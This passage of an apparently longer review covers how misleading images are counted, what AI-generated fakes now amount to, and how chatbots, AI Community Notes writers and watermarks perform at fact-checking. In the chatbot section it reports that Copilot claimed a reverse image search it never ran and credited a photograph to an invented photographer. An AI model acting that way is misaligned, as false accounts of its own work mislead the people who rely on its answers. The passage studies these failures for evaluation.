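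The labels are accurate enough to show broad patterns but not fine ones. The model chose the same main mechanism as a human expert for 49.1 per cent of posts, while the two experts agreed with each other on 65.2 per cent. The 79.3 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier comes from an easier test, in which experts accepted or rejected a proposed label. Accuracy also varied by label. The experts accepted only three of eight "staged" labels, though eight cases are too few for a reliable rate.

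Borenstein and colleagues also ran the model on 3,629 human-labelled items from *AMMeBa*. When the model called an image out of context, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but it missed 28 per cent of such images. It found only 16 per cent of the wrong dates, probably because its instructions were to choose "place" whenever both the date and the place were wrong, as they are in the flood post. If it made the same errors on Community Notes, its counts there are too low for out-of-context images and much too low for wrong dates.

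In the Community Notes data, the most common type was the slanted image, which a post identifies correctly but uses to support a misleading conclusion. Over 7,000 posts had one. Decorative and out-of-context images followed. In the *AMMeBa* sample, out-of-context images were clearly the largest group. The same model labelled both sets, so most of the difference must come from the posts themselves. Professional fact-checkers may prefer cases they can settle by finding the original photograph, while X users also object to exaggeration.

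AI-generated images were about as common on Community Notes as forged ones, such as fake documents, and more common than any kind of photo editing except changed text. They were overrepresented among misleading posts about technology and science, though they may still be a minority of those posts.

Vaccine misinformation relied on screenshots of news stories, which lend a claim the authority of journalism. One showed the headline "Growing Number of Leprosy Cases Reported After COVID-19 Vaccination". According to the note, the cases were immune reactions in people who already carried the bacteria. Posts about war often reused old pictures, such as a photograph of a 2023 Houthi parade posted in 2025 with the words "Yemen is READY!" Posts about sporting rivalries relied on invented statistics. A reverse image search would help identify the parade photograph, but it would do very little to check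 the headline and nothing to check the statistics.

### AI-generated content since 2025

Fact-checkers now see far more AI-generated material than *AMMeBa* recorded. In *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), the charity Full Fact reported suspecting AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it warned that this was not a rigorous count. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

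The share is lower across the European Union and Norway. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory's network of fact-checkers, found that 235 of 1,525 fact-checking articles in September 2026 (15 per cent) involved AI. Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) gives 253 of 1,397 (18 per cent) for July. The share dropped in August and then rose, so a single month is a poor guide to the trend. EDMO counts articles, so a fake that ten organisations debunk can add ten to its total. One of the five most widely circulated false stories in September was AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet.

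| Count | Who chose the items | Period | AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour and colleagues | English-language fact-checkers | To November 2023 | Rare until spring 2023, then nearly as common as ordinary photo edits |
| Borenstein and colleagues | X users | January 2021 to January 2026 | About as common as forged images |
| EDMO | 35 European fact-checking organisations | September 2026 | 15% of articles |
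| Full Fact | Its own fact-checkers | Reported in October 2026 | Nearly a quarter of what it checks |

Much of this material seems unlikely to do serious harm. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged 94 substantively false or misleading. Only 46 of the 112 (41.1 per cent) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, financial loss through scams, or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential.

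The assessors judged potential harm using a model from earlier research and did not measure what happened to the people who saw the items. The researchers also call the sample a snapshot, so 41.1 per cent is not an estimate for all AI fakes in circulation. The share among those would be lower if fact-checkers tend to choose items that look dangerous.

### Do the datasets match?

The counts support the research effort on out-of-context images, which are the largest group in *AMMeBa* and the third largest on Community Notes. About four in ten of the datasets that Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues audited have labels for cross-modal inconsistency.

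Dufour and colleagues found text in about 80 per cent of misleading images, and in most out-of-context cases the false context was written on the image. NewsCLIPpings instead pairs news photographs that have no added text with separate captions, so a detector trained on it might do badly on a flood picture with "our high street this morning" printed across it. Added text can also make a reverse image search less useful.

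Video is a bigger gap. Only five of the 16 claim-detection datasets that Akhtar and colleagues listed in 2023 include it, and nine datasets they listed for out-of-context use contain only still images and text. Newer collections such as VeriTaS include video, but the experiments described in earlier sections mostly used still images.

The usual tasks are a poor fit for slanted images, the largest group on Community Notes. The post about Apple, Google and DeepSeek would pass a check that the image matches the text, because both are about the ban. To catch the error, a system has to detect that the post presents a restriction in parts of Europe as worldwide. Decorative images, the second largest group, need only an ordinary check of the text. As the share of AI-generated images has grown, research on them has become more relevant, and detectors' failures on new generators are more serious than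 they would have been in 2022.

### What counts of flagged posts leave out

Every count in this section is based on posts that somebody chose to examine, and that choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose that fact-checkers examine half of all misleading AI-generated images, a tenth of out-of-context images and one in fifty slanted images. Their counts would overstate the AI-generated share of misleading images.

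| Kind of image | Shared | Share of all | Checked | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of context | 600 | 60% | 60 | 52% |
| Slanted | 300 | 30% | 6 | 5% |
| AI-generated | 100 | 10% | 50 | 43% |

If the fact-checkers then grew more worried about AI and examined 80 of the 100 generated images, the AI share of their work would rise to 55 per cent with no change in what people shared. Full Fact's figure of nearly a quarter is therefore good evidence of what fact-checkers now work on, but much weaker evidence of what appears in an ordinary feed.

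Dufour and colleagues acknowledge the problem but assume that fact-checkers' choices roughly follow impact or harm. That is plausible for viral posts but less so for material that platforms remove quickly, because the raters could label an image only if a copy of the original post still existed, and the most harmful posts may be the most likely to disappear. The study is also limited to English, and fact-checkers in other languages may see a different mix of misinformation.

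Community Notes also filters which posts get counted. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which sorted noted posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media, found that users were slower to report AI-generated media but agreed more strongly about it once someone had identified it. Datasets that keep only notes rated helpful, such as the 94,343 notes in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), may therefore contain too many AI cases and too few slanted ones, which people are more likely to argue about.

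Researchers could avoid most of this by sampling posts at random and checking each one. Dufour and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Yang and others did this with political images on Facebook and found that a large number contained misinformation. The method requires a lot of labelling, most of it of harmless pictures, and that study covered one subject on one platform. A random sample would also count a picture seen by ten people the same as one seen by ten million, so an estimate of what people see would need to weight each post by its views.

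## Checking systems in use

Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight and finding it nearly done in the morning. Mike Caulfield, who studies online information, has built automated fact-checkers for eight years. He made this agent in about a month and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. The photographs were new to it and included fakes, genuine images, and genuine images with false captions.

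One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children, though the publisher had announced that the Xbox version would reach North American shops in June 2005. Another post showed the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph of him on a film set in a black T-shirt and checked skirt, and matched the paper in his hand and a truck's taillight in both images. In many other cases, it found that someone had already debunked the picture or a variation of it. Such debunks would count as leaked evidence in a benchmark, but they are useful to working fact-checkers.

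The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and its partners add to AI-made pictures. The Bieber picture had this watermark, so a 30-second manual check would have shown that AI was involved. Caulfield added such checks to a couple of the results, including the one for a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. That picture also had the watermark, but the watermark could not show which part AI had made, and Kennedy really did wear a brace.

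Caulfield judged the results himself, calling them brilliant but saying that they need human validation. He published a few of the 82 checks and gave no count of errors. This is good evidence that an agent can find obscure clues and trace altered photographs without supervision, but weak evidence of how often the agent is wrong. Even if an independent checker had confirmed all 82 answers, the error rate on similar photographs could plausibly be as high as 3.6 per cent.

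### Public chatbots as image checkers

Most people who want to check a picture will ask an ordinary chatbot. In February 2026, Full Fact began questioning several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing each fact-check. Its reporters worded the questions neutrally, as a reader might. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Going by Full Fact's descriptions, 14 of the 33 involved fake or edited media and 13 involved footage that the chatbots misidentified. Grok, for example, misidentified footage of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks, the same kind of mistake as accepting the flood post. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

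The chatbots often corrected their answers after Full Fact published its article, which they sometimes cited. The benchmarks with leaked evidence suggest this would happen, but later corrections don't help people who ask in the first few hours.

Full Fact reported 39 errors but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can work out an error rate. OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel, which differs from the consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Full Fact's articles were probably online by then, so the retest is weak evidence of how Gemini would have done on the first day.

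*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center. Researchers gave seven chatbots ten genuine press photographs of known origin and asked for the place, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers. Every chatbot also called at least one real photograph AI-generated.

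The main cause was that the chatbots mostly described the picture in words and then searched for the words, and one description can fit thousands of pictures. Reverse image search instead compares the colours, shapes and patterns in a picture with those in a database. One of the ten photographs showed the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity used a Spanish-looking number plate and the muddy water to correctly identify the city, date and photographer. Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach", and answered that the flood was in Venice, Italy. Copilot's answer about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar listed a reverse image search that it had never run and credited the picture to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

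AI-generated video was harder still. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested it in *AI Fools Itself* for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermark with a free tool, and asked each chatbot whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failed without the watermark | Failed with the watermark |
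|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

Refusals to answer counted as failures. A fair test needs both real and fake items, but all the videos were fake and all the Tow Center's photographs were real. A chatbot that always answered "real" would therefore get every video wrong and never mistake a photograph for a fake.

Chatbots seem to do better with written claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. But chatbots can still get written questions about recent news wrong. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a *Wired* test in which some gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

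### Tools with people in the loop

Georgetown University's TrueMedia, now in a closed trial, offers two separate checks. TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes an authenticity check, which uses several detectors to look for AI generation or manipulation in images and audio, and a veracity check for text. TrueMedia's *Tools* states that a human checks every decision a model makes. Both checks could correctly pass the flood post, so a member of the forensics team would have to notice that its photograph and caption don't belong together.

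The largest experiment is on X, where AI accounts have written Community Notes alongside human volunteers since September 2025. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X has also tested a feature that lets human contributors request an AI draft, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

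Two studies seem to disagree on whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes European-style moderation rules. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human ones.

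The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI accounts can write only about posts that enough users have flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that few raters see. Comparing notes on the same posts corrects for this, but still disfavours AI notes, which usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only notes with at least 30 ratings, the display rates were almost equal, at 27.9 per cent for AI and 27.0 per cent for people. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI notes helpful than of the human notes.

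Li and Bakker's AI note writer first has Grok search the web and X. GPT-5-mini then decides whether the post needs a note and whether the evidence is good enough, and writes the note. Software checks the links, length and quality before submission. The AI writer's advantage over people was smallest on posts about AI-generated content. It had no reverse image search and could not read SynthID watermarks, which Li and Bakker say would be easy to add.

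Ratings measure what X users find helpful, so they are only indirect evidence of accuracy. They are better evidence that a note was unnecessary. Among the AI notes that Purnell studied, "note not needed" was the most common reason for a "not helpful" rating. One note correctly explained the origin of a meme character under a post that was only a joke.

An AI fact-checker's error can also spread despite human review. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft AI note that wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The video was genuine and from October 2025. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted.

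### Provenance records and watermarks

Under the C2PA standard (from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a camera attaches a cryptographically protected provenance record to each picture, and editing software updates it. An intact record is good evidence of which camera took a picture and how someone edited it. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Proof that the photograph is genuine does not show that the missile was Iranian.

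The flood post has the same problem, because adding a false caption doesn't change the file. If the record included the date and place, a checker could compare them with the caption. But a 2014 photograph predates the standard, and social media platforms regularly strip such data from newer ones. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose own software deleted the records on import. After the organisation fixed that, its publishing system still removed the records before readers saw the pictures. Some news organisations also give photographers in hostile places cameras without the feature, since the record could reveal a location. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a picture is fake.

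Some AI generators add watermarks to what they produce. Gemini recognised Google's own images in all five of NewsGuard's tests, even after the researchers had removed the visible mark. Indicator reports that the technology firms Kakao and ElevenLabs are adopting Google's SynthID watermark and that OpenAI has launched a web tool for recognising pictures made with its products. A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited a picture. The lack of one shows very little, because not every generator adds them and the flood photograph, which was not made with AI, would have none.

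### What visual investigators find harder

Journalists who reconstruct events from footage rely on comparing several recordings of the same moment. In CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says that far less material was available from Iran and Gaza than from Syria and Ukraine. She thinks this is partly because people who commit abuses have learned how dangerous footage is to them. Satellite pictures are scarcer too, because in April 2026 the company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East.

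Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, describes a different problem in Gaza, where people have published so much about such a small area that incidents are hard to tell apart. He also mentions censorship and platforms' moderation. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture says that most of the material his group uses from Gaza comes through channels such as Telegram groups, some of which admit investigators only because members trust them. These are a few practitioners' impressions, not counts of footage, but they suggest a limit on automated checking, since an agent can't find an earlier copy that exists only in a closed group.

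Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools, has the most trouble spotting hybrid pictures, such as a real photograph of a soldier with only the badge changed. He advises combining detectors with old-fashioned investigation. Imogen Piper of the *Washington Post* worries more about convincing people that real footage is real than about exposing fakes.

### Time and cost

Van Ess writes in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide du journaliste pour détecter les contenus générés par l'IA* that traditional checks take hours or days, while AI can produce misinformation in minutes. The table compares reported times for different parts of the work.

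| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Debunking a typical claim by hand and writing the article | About a day |
| One claim, in the fastest version of Upravitelev and colleagues' system | 76 seconds |
| One photograph in Caulfield's trial, if the run lasted eight hours | About 6 minutes |
| Wait for raters' verdict on an AI note on X (median) | 6 hours |

People account for most of the delay. X's raters took about as long on AI notes as on human ones, so writing notes faster did not speed up verdicts. Purnell's study also implies that, at a minute and a half per rating, raters spent about 7.6 hours on AI notes for each one that X displayed, compared with 22.7 hours for human notes.

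Purnell estimates that the AI accounts' work over seven months was worth between $578,000 and $3.5 million, based on what professionals would have charged to write the notes. This is too generous because it includes all 31,464 notes, although X displayed only 5,673, and leaves out the cost of running the models. Purnell subtracts $103,500 from this value for the time raters spent on notes they thought unnecessary. Rating all the AI notes would cost $646,500 at the same hourly rate, which is more than the lowest estimate of the benefit.

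Caulfield doesn't report what his run cost. Abdali and colleagues' 2022 concern about heavy computing matters less for a fact-checker with 82 photographs, who will probably spend longer reviewing the answers than waiting for them, but it still applies to a whole platform. An agent that takes six minutes per post would need about 700 times the half second that Ai and colleagues say platforms can spare. X avoids most of that work by limiting AI writers to posts that users have flagged, but the check then begins only after people have seen the post.
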